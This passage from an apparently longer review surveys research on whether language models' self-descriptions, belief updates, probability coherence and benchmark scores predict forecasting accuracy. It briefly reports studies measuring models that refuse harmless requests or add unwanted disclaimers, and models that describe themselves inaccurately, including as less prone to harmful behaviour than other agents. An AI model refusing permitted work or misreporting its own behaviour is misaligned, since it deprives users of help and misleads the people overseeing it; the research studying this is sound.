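| Respondent | Weight of usefulness | Weight of ease of use |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

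Ease of use mattered most to people, while usefulness had the larger weight in all four models. The questionnaire is internally consistent in both people and models, but its parts relate to one another differently in the two groups.

### Self-description and behaviour

A questionnaire written for people might fail with models because it asks about the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five stable traits, each with a reliability of at least 0.93.

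Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the five traits. The last column below gives the reliability of those ratings.

| Trait | Correlation of self-description with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Deference (withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.31 |
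| Guardedness (cautious, refuses) | −0.14 | 0.62 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles) | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. With only 25 models, the correlation for any one trait is very uncertain, but poor ratings probably don't explain the low average. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, and models' descriptions of their own guardedness still didn't match them. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the best result, but how verbose a model said it was had almost no correlation with how many words it wrote (0.12).

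The models' rankings also depended on the format of the questions. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies directly and through short scenarios with four options, the two sets of rankings were unrelated (correlation of −0.07).

Using other AI models as judges could have hidden part of the failure. Self-described responsiveness correlated 0.53 with ratings by a panel of three models and 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it is a reason not to validate a model's self-description with ratings from other models.

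Other, less precise studies found similar results. Among the 24 models in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, self-rated altruism correlated 0.36 with altruistic choices, though the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.66. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that self-reported traits matched the expected behaviour about as often as they would by chance in small and mid-sized models, and only sporadically in the largest.

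Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, offer a likely explanation. They measured how often models did things such as giving in to pushback, then asked the models to predict their own rates. The models' predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about "capable AI agents in general". A model's self-description predicted its behaviour no better than other models' self-descriptions did. Models also described themselves as less prone to harmful behaviour than a generic agent.

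If this holds for thinking styles, a model that agrees it "should revise its beliefs in response to new evidence" is mostly describing what AI assistants are supposed to do. Measuring how often it revises its forecasts, and whether the revisions make them more accurate, would be far more informative.

### The missing link with forecasting

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's score on any of these human tests predicts how accurately it forecasts. The Forecasting Proficiency Test takes one hour and predicts accuracy well in people, but no one seems to have given models the full test and compared their results with their later forecasting records.

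The test's cognitive tasks would be a doubtful choice for strong models, since Merkle and colleagues found that most of them are more informative about people of below-average ability. The forecasting questions don't have this limit, and scoring them doesn't require assuming that models and people share a trait, but a model's results on them are just another forecasting record.

A proper study would need many models. With 25 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.40 to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 85 independent models. Versions from the same developer are not independent. The models should also forecast under the same instructions and with the same access to news, as Metaculus's simple bots do.

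Even a strong correlation between reflection test scores and accuracy could be misleading, because newer and larger models tend to improve at many things at once. Sühr and colleagues make this point about benchmarks in general, which may correlate with one another only because models trained with more computing power do better on all of them. A reflection test would have to predict accuracy among models of similar size and age to show that it measures something more specific.

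Researchers disagree about whether to start from human traits. Sühr and colleagues want new traits based on how models differ. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) would start with theories of human ability, because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" in the human sense anyway. Researchers would then revise those theories where tests don't relate to each other as expected. Freiesleben also notes that researchers can give the same model as many tests as they like, a practical advantage over human psychology. Either starting point would work for predicting how well models forecast, as long as someone compares the scores with the models' accuracy on questions that have since resolved.

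## How models update beliefs and whether their probabilities cohere

How human forecasters revise their probabilities predicts their accuracy better than the tests they take beforehand, and people whose probabilities are consistent with one another also tend to be more accurate. Researchers can measure both habits in a language model without asking it to describe itself. They can also ask one copy of a model a question with a piece of news and a fresh copy the same question without it, a comparison that is impossible with people.

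### What a correct update looks like

Suppose a forecaster gives a minister a 20% chance of resigning this month, and then reads that the minister has cancelled a foreign trip. Ministers who are about to resign cancel trips three times as often as other ministers do. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

odds after the news = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such ministers, 20 resign and 80 stay. If 12 of the 20 and 16 of the 80 cancel a trip, then 12 of the 28 who cancel will resign, which is about 43%.

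A model that answers 30% has moved in the right direction but not far enough. In log odds, a scale on which separate pieces of evidence add together, it has moved about half as far as it should have.

Real news has no known likelihood ratio, so researchers have either taken the ratio from the model's own probabilities or used human forecasters as the standard.

### Checking a model against its own probabilities

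Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took the first approach. A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the researchers could read off its beliefs without asking for them. One of their examples concerns a person's favourite author:

- The prior compares how likely the model thinks "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" are as endings to "My favourite author is".
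- The posterior makes the same comparison after the person has said that they prefer reading social observers.
- The likelihood ratio compares how probable that remark is when the person's favourite author is Austen and when it is Shakespeare.

The researchers' Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates, which they calculated for 6,460 combinations of answers, remarks and earlier conversation. The expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The observed update is the logarithm of the posterior ratio minus the logarithm of the prior ratio.

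The coefficient was 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Across the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely.

But a correlation doesn't measure how far the models moved, so a model that always made exactly half the correct update would still have a correlation of 1. The slope of observed against expected updates does measure this, and it was below 1 in every model. The slopes that Imran and colleagues list range from 0.30 to 0.48. With a slope of 0.48, a model in the minister example would go from 20% to 30%, instead of to 43%.

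The low slopes do not establish that all these models underreact to evidence. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain them, but found that they were lowest for remarks to which the models assigned low probability. Noise is another likely cause. The probability of a remark depends on its exact wording as well as its meaning, and random error in the expected update flattens the slope even if the model updates perfectly. The models were also small text predictors that had not yet been trained as assistants.

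Training can improve how models update, at least on narrow tasks. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models infer a user's preferences over several rounds of flight recommendations. The models' predictions improved less with each round than Bayes' rule implies they should. The researchers then trained the models to imitate a program that applied the rule exactly, and the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. It may not carry over to forecasting political events such as coups, whose probabilities are much harder to describe mathematically than a user's taste in flights.

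### Revising forecasts after news

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses human forecasters as the standard for judging how models update. The researchers paired yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news articles, producing 1,613 pairs. They treated new comments on a question as a sign that something had happened, then searched for an article from the week before each comment that resembled it. Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered each question twice, once as of the day it opened and once with the news. The researchers compared the change in each model's answer with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

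In the article's results, the models matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) in only 21% to 35% of cases, and choosing among the three at random would match it in a third. These results are worse than the article's conclusion suggests, which is that models often get the direction right but don't move far enough.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, though. They stated their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, while the crowd's confidence could change by a single percentage point. If the crowd went from 60% to 61%, a model that reasonably answered 6 both times counted as failing to follow it. The article also defines the crowd's confidence as its probability for the answer that turned out to be correct, and the model's as its probability of "yes". If the researchers calculated them that way, a model that followed the crowd would appear to move in the opposite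 direction whenever the correct answer was "no".

When Yuan and colleagues asked models whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time, which is better than chance. However, the larger models strongly favoured "not at all", which would often match the crowd if its forecast often stayed the same. Giving the models all the news since the question opened, rather than just the latest item, made the two larger ones agree with the crowd less often. This fits Prophet Arena's finding that traders reacted to late news faster than models did, but models this small are a poor guide to the best current forecasters.

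### When probabilities don't add up

Researchers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another without a human standard or a known outcome. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a party will win an election and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that it won't, for a total of 110%. If these were prices, a trader could sell the model one ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the party wins and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this, with a guaranteed profit for one side, a Dutch book.

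Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks of this kind. They scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee in a market whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. For an event and its opposite, with stated probabilities *p* and *q*, the score is:

−2 × ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. The trader's best response to these forecasts is to bet as though the true chances were about 45% and 55%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057 because an error of the same size is more serious near 0% or 100%. If an event forecast at 1% really has an 11% chance, it is eleven times as likely as forecast.

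By this standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites more than half the time. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with worse Brier scores across the models tested, for questions from forecasting sites and questions written from news articles.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
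| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, then A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: error rate on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check on conditional probabilities did best. For example, if a prime minister has a 40% chance of resigning and a resignation would bring a 50% chance of an early election, the chance of both should be 20%. This check is more informative than the one on opposites, probably because a model can pass that one by answering 50% to everything. But the 0.92 correlation is the highest of many, so it is probably an overestimate. The combined checks did only slightly better than MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and better models tend to do well on all of these measures.

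### Newer models and the way researchers ask

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Each model received 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities for the next day's return. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events they could build from them, each in a separate conversation.

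In one case, a model gave a probability of 40% to one range, 38.3% to the next and 81.7% to the two combined. The first two add up to 78.3%, about 3.3 points less than the combined figure. Moving each of the three probabilities by 1.1 points would close the gap. The study measures incoherence by the smallest adjustment that does this, which also equals the profit a trader could guarantee per dollar of bets.

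Average incoherence ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' coherence and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.91, but their Brier scores differed little, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216 on the 0-to-1 scale.

That 0.91 probably overstates how much coherence would reveal about forecasts of elections or wars. The next day's return is close to unpredictable, so the best available forecast is roughly how often returns fall in each range. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who always gave those frequencies would expect a Brier score of about 0.205. Forecasters do worse mainly by departing from those frequencies, and departures that differ from event to event also make their forecasts incoherent. Probabilities that are typically off by 14 percentage points add about 0.02 to the Brier score, which is the whole difference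 between the best and worst models. Political forecasts also depend on knowledge of the country, which a forecaster can lack and still be perfectly coherent.

Coherence also depends on how researchers ask the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one conversation, its incoherence almost disappeared. Incoherence increased when they added a news headline, or a note in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. The same note came with questions about opposite events, and if a model moves towards 70% on both an event and its opposite, the two probabilities will add up to more than 100%. The model gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence. Researchers comparing the coherence of different models therefore have to keep the questions, their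 context and their grouping fixed.

### Whether consistent forecasts are more accurate

If inconsistent forecasts tend to be less accurate, making them more consistent might improve their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini by generating related questions and adjusting the answers to be more consistent with one another. The forecasts improved on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

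Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why this is difficult. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second outcome can't be likelier than the first, and the smallest correction changes both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first forecast was already right and becomes less accurate, so someone who needed only that forecast is worse off.

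The researchers' solution is to look at the reasons behind each forecast. GPT-5.1, with web search, first forecast each question along with several related ones, about seven in all. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, then read the whole group of forecasts and their reasoning and gave a new probability for each question. The researchers had trained Qwen3.6 to be accurate and consistent and to stay close to the original forecasts.

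They tested the system on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, a 9.3% improvement, and the three measures of inconsistency fell by between 82% and 90%. They also tested versions of the system with a part removed, and some simpler methods. In the table, negative numbers are improvements, and the last column covers "ladder" questions like the two about the candidate's margin.

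| Method | Brier score | Totals that miss 100% | Ladder violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Not trained for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest correction that makes forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
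| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The most direct evidence is in the second row, where the system was just as accurate without any training for consistency. Replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same question also made no clear difference to accuracy. Most of the gain depended on the written reasoning, since the improvement shrank to 2.7% without it. The plain average of ten runs was not significantly less accurate than the full method, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts.

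The full method is valuable to someone who needs forecasts that are both accurate and consistent. A government can't plan with a 40% chance of at least 1,000 flood victims and a 50% chance of at least 5,000, because the larger toll can't be more likely than the smaller one. But making forecasts consistent does little for accuracy by itself, and GPT-5.1 became less accurate when it reconciled its own forecasts without seeing the reasoning again.

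### Keeping a written record of beliefs

Another way to improve updating is to make a model write down its beliefs as it works. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that searches the web in up to ten steps. At each step it records a probability, its confidence, the main evidence on both sides and the questions still open. Murphy compared it with the same system without this record on 400 past ForecastBench questions. Half were market questions, for which both systems also saw the market price. The table gives Brier Index scores, where higher is better.

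| Model | Market questions, no record | Market questions, with record | Change over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 | −0.4 |

The record clearly helped the two Gemini models, almost entirely on market questions, and did not help GPT-5.4. Murphy doesn't know why. Without the record, all three models adjusted the market prices and scored worse than the 81.5 they would have gotten by copying them. With the record, the Gemini models' answers to the same question varied only a third as much from run to run. They may have stopped moving away from a good starting point, which would be a real improvement in updating but less impressive than drawing better conclusions from evidence. Murphy's tests were all backtests, and a second model flagged 1.5% of the search results as containing information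 from after the forecast date.

Murphy also tried applying Bayes' rule explicitly. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. The system added 0.5 to each rating to avoid dividing by zero, then used the ratio of the two results as the likelihood ratio. Ratings of 6 and 2 give 6.5 / 2.5 = 2.6, which would raise a 20% forecast to 39%.

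Search results repeat one another. If ten articles cover the same leaked letter, multiplying their ten ratios would count the letter ten times and make the forecast far too confident. Murphy therefore weakened every update by a common factor. At 0.35, the value that worked best for the most accurate version, the same ratings raise 20% only to 26%. On 80 questions, that version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the system that let the model write its new probability and 63.1 for making no update. The explicit method scored lower than letting the model write its probability even though Murphy chose the factor on the same questions, which should have favoured the explicit method.

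This is another reason to be cautious about claims that models underreact. A model that updates only a third as far as a simple calculation suggests may be sensibly discounting news it has effectively seen before.

### Advice in prompts

Less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by at least 6% in each year of the Good Judgment Project. The easiest way to give a model similar training is to put the advice in its instructions. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 such prompts on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, two of the researchers, had helped run the human experiments. Each model was asked 100 questions, once with a plain request for a probability and once with each of the 37 prompts added to that request.

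| Added instruction | Change in Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Reason in frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from a base rate | −0.011 |
| Think step by step | −0.011 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

None of the 37 prompts improved accuracy significantly. The frequency prompt came closest, with a p-value of about 0.01 when considered alone. One such result by chance isn't surprising among 37 prompts, and the usual correction for testing many prompts raises the p-value to 0.13. The base-rate prompt improved the average score by about 5%, which is close to the smallest yearly effect of human training. A benefit of that size could be real even though this study couldn't confirm it.

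The last two prompts did more harm than chance would explain. Forecasts with the Bayesian prompt averaged 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 points for the plain request. The models had no access to news, so they had little evidence to update on. They may have invented likelihood ratios for facts they already knew and become overconfident by multiplying them. The same prompt might do less harm when models have real evidence to weigh, though Murphy's explicit version of Bayes' rule also did worse than leaving the update to the model.

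In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, and again found no prompt that robustly helped. Models have presumably already read a lot about base rates. Telling them to use base rates is a much weaker intervention than the training on outcomes and reasoning that improved accuracy in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*.

### Which human signals carry over

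| Signal in people | Closest measure in a model | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| How often they update | How often someone asks the model | The operator decides |
| Time spent deliberating | Length of reasoning, number of searches | The operator sets the limits |
| Size of updates | Change in the answer after new information | Random variation looks like updating |
| Coherence | Consistency checks | Developers can train for it directly |

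Frequent updating is a sign of good judgment in a person because it takes effort, but a program can easily query any model every morning. The forecasts will probably be better for being current, but the number of updates is not evidence of the model's judgment.

Update size is more promising, as long as researchers separate real revisions from noise. Without the written record, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the same market question had a standard deviation of about 9 points from run to run. If that variation follows a bell curve, two runs with identical information will differ by about 11 points on average. People's revisions in the Good Judgment Project averaged 20 points, so noise alone could produce an apparent update about half that size. Asking the question several times on each date and averaging the answers would remove most of this noise.

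Researchers can then apply the test for excessive movement used on people, which compares the sum of a forecaster's squared changes with the total that the first forecast allows. Murphy reports one run of the system on whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. The forecast started at 50%, fell to 5% after the first search, rose to 65% when the system found the executive order renaming the gulf, and ended at 28% after it considered that the site used static maps. The site did not show the name by then, so the forecast's last change is a drop to zero. The squared changes total 0.78, about three times the 0.25 that a starting forecast of 50% allows. Yet this was the best of five runs, whose average forecast was 57%, so large swings on a single question don't show poor judgment. Over several hundred questions, the same calculation would show whether a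 model habitually overreacts to what it has just read.

Coherence is the easiest signal to transfer from people to models, because the same rules of probability apply to both and researchers can measure it before outcomes are known. For example, Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks that can be scored today, on questions that resolve by 2028. But coherence is a useful sign of good judgment in people partly because few of them practise it for its own sake. The version of Qwen3.6 that could not see the reasoning removed about four fifths of the inconsistencies but improved accuracy by only 2.7%. After training of that kind, a model's coherence would be a much weaker sign of how well it forecasts.

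## What benchmark scores have in common, and whether it includes judgment

Developers publish benchmark scores for almost every new language model. If scores on maths, coding and reasoning also predicted how well a model forecasts, nobody would need a separate test of its judgment. For them to do so, the scores would have to share a general factor (a single dimension that explains much of the correlation between them), and models that rank high on it would have to be good forecasters.

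### The general factor

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 when both tested the same kind of skill, such as maths, and 0.68 when they tested different kinds. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a maths benchmark almost as well as its rank on a second maths benchmark does.

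In the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, volunteers' scores on pattern puzzles were almost unrelated to their political knowledge, though the volunteers were unusually similar in education.

Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in 24. The median correlation over all 136 pairs is less affected by chance than any single correlation, though the pairs aren't independent because they share models and benchmarks.

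### One number for many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models reach top scores within one to three years. GPT-4, for example, got 92% on GSM8K (school maths problems) in March 2023 but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems). GPT-5 got 87% on OTIS Mock AIME in 2025 and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. Shared benchmarks like OTIS Mock AIME let the index compare models that never took the same test.

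The formula, which Epoch AI fits to all the results at once, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, which becomes its index score, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the same kind of model that researchers use for single test questions in item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of each question. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 at 150 and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. Here are two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 140:

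| Model's index score | Expected score, *α* = 0.2 | Expected score, *α* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 27% |
| 140 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 88% | 73% |

A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but Epoch AI notes that models are likely to reach the top of it quickly. A shallower benchmark stays useful over a wider range of capability.

The formula gives each model a single capability score, so the index assumes a general factor and can't be evidence for one. The median correlation between the index and its benchmarks is 0.90, partly because Epoch AI calculates the index from those same benchmarks. A single score can also hide differences between models. In an early version of the index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large reasoning budget and GPT-5 nano both scored 139.2, but they got 58% and 74% on the competition problems.

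### Why it differs from general intelligence

Take two old models and two new ones, with these invented scores:

| Model | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 30 | 40 |
| Old model B | 40 | 30 |
| New model C | 80 | 90 |
| New model D | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, the correlation between maths and coding scores is 0.92. Within each generation it is −1, because the model that is better at maths is worse at coding. Someone who chose between C and D by their maths scores would therefore get the model that is worse at coding.

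Epoch AI uses rank correlations, and the rank correlation in this example is lower, at 0.6. Adding a third generation with the same pattern would raise it to 0.83. Epoch AI's median of 0.73 could therefore occur even if, among models of the same generation, a high score on one benchmark didn't predict a high score on another, or even predicted a low one.

Among children aged 6 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Intelligence tests avoid this problem by comparing people with others of their own age. Language models vary widely in size and training, and newer ones tend to be better at nearly everything. Epoch AI acknowledges that this affects the correlations it finds between benchmarks. Its results for one test of software tasks cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any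 test.

Recent models from different companies rank differently depending on the subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. These gaps are small. By late October 2026, Fable 5.1's overall score was 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so the index can shift by as much as the gap between two leading models.

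### Separating ability from size

In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate what models can do from how large they are. The data cover 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks, including solving logic puzzles, detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64.

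Other researchers had already found a general factor in data like these. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and reported a factor, which they called artificial general ability, that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. Kearns suspected that such factors mostly reflect the number of parameters, and built a statistical model that takes size into account in three steps.

1. It converts each score to log((score − chance) / (1 − score)), where chance is the score from guessing. On a task with two options, going from 75% to 83% then counts as 0.66 and going from 90% to 98% as 1.79, because the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove.
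2. It treats the converted scores as the product of five underlying capabilities plus noise specific to each task. The noise matters because a confusing instruction can lower a score without reflecting any lack of ability.
3. It lets each capability depend on the logarithm of the model's size.

The table shows how much of the variance that tasks share belongs to each of the largest factors.

| Version | Largest | Second | Third |
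|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, no size | 72% | 16% | small |
| Converted scores, no size | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Converted scores, with size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

The dominant factor split when Kearns converted the scores, before model size was included, and adding size changed almost nothing. Kearns nevertheless concludes that including size shows the factor to be illusory. All three remaining factors rise with model size, so they probably still have a good deal in common.

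In a simpler and more informative analysis in the thesis, Kearns predicted each score from model size alone and examined the variation that size didn't explain. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the share of variance along the largest single dimension fell from 62% to 49%. Unlike the models in the invented example, models that do better than their size predicts on one task tend to do so on others. But size is only a rough stand-in for a model's generation, because a small recent model can outperform a large old one. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore come from newer models being better at everything.

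Kearns also tested whether capabilities estimated from 18 tasks could predict scores on the remaining one, fitting the prediction to the bottom 80% of scores and testing it on the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new method, 1.47 for an older method that also used the other tasks, and 3.56 for size alone. The new method's advantage over the older one was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task, but the new method did better than size alone on all 19 tasks. A model's other scores therefore help predict how it will do on a new task, at least when that task is another short multiple-choice test.

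### Faults in the benchmarks

Any general factor also depends on the quality of the benchmarks used to derive it. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 445 that introduced a benchmark suitable for their review. Nearly all of these benchmarks had at least one weakness.

About a fifth of the papers didn't define what their benchmark measured. Of those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, such as a definition of "harmlessness". Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% chose some questions because they were easy to obtain. For instance, questions taken from exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model that does well on them may still fail with harder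 numbers.

The review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish without peer review, and two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, which is one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Clear definition, but no separate scores for reading and logic |
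| Measure nothing else | Slips in arithmetic can lower scores |
| Use representative questions | Varied questions that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| State the limits of reused material | All the questions were new |
| Prepare for leaks | No secret questions; models did worse on a new, similar set |
| Compare models statistically | Several runs, with their spread |
| Analyse errors | No analysis |
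| Justify the benchmark's validity | Little on how school maths relates to reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but that treating it as a test of logical reasoning is a problem. Treating a general index as a test of judgment has the same problem. Live forecasting contests are good at avoiding leaked answers but less good at isolating judgment, because a forecast also depends on the news and market prices a model can see.

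### What would make a benchmark valid

Psychologists disagree about what it takes to justify a test. Freiesleben compares three theories, which would give different answers about a benchmark that supposedly measures judgment:

- **Causal.** Judgment must exist as a real property of the model, and differences in it must cause differences in scores. Borsboom defends this view.
- **Inferential.** The evidence must support what people conclude from the score and how they use it, for example to choose a model for flood forecasts. This view comes from Messick and Kane.
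- **Nomological.** The score must relate to other measures as a theory of judgment predicts. Cronbach and Meehl proposed this in 1955, and called the web of predicted relations a nomological network.

Freiesleben argues for nomological networks. The causal theory requires proof that a model has an inner property called reasoning or judgment, but researchers who study models' inner workings have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling where Paris is. The inferential theory doesn't require that proof, but it is little help in deciding what judgment is.

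Freiesleben would test reasoning by starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities above them and a general factor at the top. Researchers would write a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then check that this score correlates with working memory, as the theory predicts, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. If either check fails, the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That is sensible while benchmarks are this poor, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

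Borsboom objects to such networks because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Two tests can correlate without measuring what their names suggest. Freiesleben replies that real causes would produce correlations, so a test that fits the network has passed at least a necessary check. He thinks a good fit gives some justification for describing models in human terms even without such causes.

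Epoch AI's results strengthen the objection. If nearly all benchmarks correlate because newer models are better at everything, a prediction that two of them will correlate will almost certainly be correct, even when one is a trivia quiz mislabeled as a test of judgment. The prediction that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence would probably fail, even if the two were unrelated among models of the same generation.

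A useful network for judgment would therefore need predictions about models of similar size and age. For example, their forecasting accuracy should correlate more strongly with the consistency of their conditional probabilities than with trivia knowledge. Someone who only wants to choose a forecaster can skip most of this debate, but it matters more to anyone who wants to claim that a model has good judgment.

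### What right-or-wrong scores leave out

Most benchmarks don't ask models how sure they are. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% rely at least partly on exact matching, which only checks whether an answer is correct. Suppose three models each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right:

| Model's confidence in its answers | Correct | Brier score, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% every time | 80 | 0.196 |
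| 80% every time | 80 | 0.160 |
| 95% on 60 questions (57 correct), 57.5% on 40 (23 correct) | 80 | 0.126 |

Two models that answer the same number of questions correctly would rank equal on an ordinary benchmark, but one is a much better forecaster if it assigns lower confidence to the answers it is more likely to get wrong. This kind of discrimination set good forecasters apart in the Good Judgment Project. A general factor in right-or-wrong scores may still correlate with that ability, but only forecasting results can show whether it does.

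### Does general capability predict forecasting accuracy?

The ForecastBench paper by Karger and colleagues made an early comparison of models' forecasting scores with two rough measures of general capability. One was their rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers, and the other was the computing power used to train them. Models that ranked higher on either measure tended to forecast better.

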